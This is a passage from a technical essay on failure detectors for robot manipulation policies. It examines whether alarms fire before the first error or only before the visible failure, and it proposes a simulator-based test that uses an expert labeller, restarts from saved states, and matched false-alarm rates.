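The same mean detection time can be early enough or too late, depending on when the first error and the point of no return occur. Suppose the time limit is 200 steps and an alarm fires at 0.18 of it, or step 36. If the first error came at step 20 and the point of no return at step 30, the alarm is too late to prevent the error or save the run. If the point of no return came at step 150 instead, the alarm still follows the error but leaves 114 steps for a rescue. If the first error came at step 50, the alarm is early enough to prevent it.

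A marked onset removes only part of this uncertainty, because it records when a failure becomes apparent. When a robot heads for the wrong cup, a viewer may not notice until the gripper has passed the right one, although the policy's error occurred a second or two earlier. Measured against a marked onset, the novelty alarm in the lane-keeping run would also count as early, even though it came after the first error.

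The $\alpha/p$ limit gives an idea of how common such cases are. About 58% of GR00T's runs on the simulated tasks in the last table failed. Suppose VLA-TuG would fire in 9% of an expert's runs on these tasks, as it did in the policy's successful runs, and that the expert would have succeeded wherever the policy failed. Then at most $0.09/0.58 \approx 16\%$ of the failures could have an alarm by the first error. Since 53% had one by the visible onset, at least 37% would have an alarm between the first error and the visible onset. The expert's false-alarm rate may well be higher than 9%, but the calculation still shows how a detector can fire before a failure is visible but after the first error.

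The time left for a rescue is just as uncertain. Podolinsky and colleagues give some examples of alarms that came soon enough. In one simulated run, VLA-TuG fired before the robot dropped a bowl into the wrong side of a dish drainer, and moving the gripper towards the correct side let the policy finish the task. The researchers present these examples as demonstrations and do not measure how often such rescues work.

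### A test that could decide

A decisive test would keep the environment the same as in the demonstrations, so that any unfamiliar state came from the policy's actions or from gaps in the recordings. It would use a simulator, which can save the complete state at every step. All the monitors would process the same recorded runs without intervening, so that each one faced the same errors.

A scripted expert, like the rule-based driver Zhang and Cho used, could easily label every state the policy reaches, which would locate the first error. The researchers should repeat the analysis with several tolerances for what counts as an error, in case the ranking of the signals depends on that choice. If the expert has several good options, such as passing a box on either side, the label should be the whole set of acceptable actions.

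To find the point of no return, the researchers would restart each failed run from its saved states and let a chosen response take over, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did. They would need to find this point separately for each response, such as drawing a new action chunk, backing off and trying again, or calling the expert after a realistic delay. If 20% of 1,000 runs fail, with 40 saved states per failure and four restarts per state, testing one response would take 32,000 restarts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used about four times as many.

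The test would then set each signal's threshold to give the same measured false-alarm rate on fresh runs, say 5%, and repeat the comparison at 1% and 10%. The rates need to be measured because alarms with the same nominal rate can interrupt very different numbers of successful runs. The test should match rates on expert runs, so that the $\alpha/p$ limit applies, and also on the policy's successful runs, to reflect what an operator would experience.

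For each signal, the results would consist of four shares of the failed runs:

- the alarm fires by the first error;
- it fires later, but early enough for the response to succeed;
- it fires too late for the response;
- it never fires.

Two simple controls would help in interpreting these shares. An alarm that fires at a random time would show how well a detector could do by chance, and a timer would show how well it could do by flagging runs that have gone on too long.

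The opposing views predict different numbers. With 5% false alarms on expert runs and 20% of runs failing, the $\alpha/p$ limit caps the first share at 25%, and a signal unrelated to the policy's weaknesses would reach about 5%. A share near 5% for novelty and 15% for doubt about the action would directly support the lateness argument. With 200 failures, that difference would be more than three standard errors, even if the two alarms were independent. If most errors come from gaps in the recordings, novelty should also score well above 5%, and adding demonstrations should reduce its advantage.

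The second share matters more to an operator. A novelty alarm might sound after the first error and still leave time for as many rescues as other alarms do, in which case replacing it would gain little on that task. Whether it leaves enough time probably depends on how forgiving the task is, so the researchers should run the test on at least two tasks, for example with a robot that pushes a block across a table and with one that carries a full glass.
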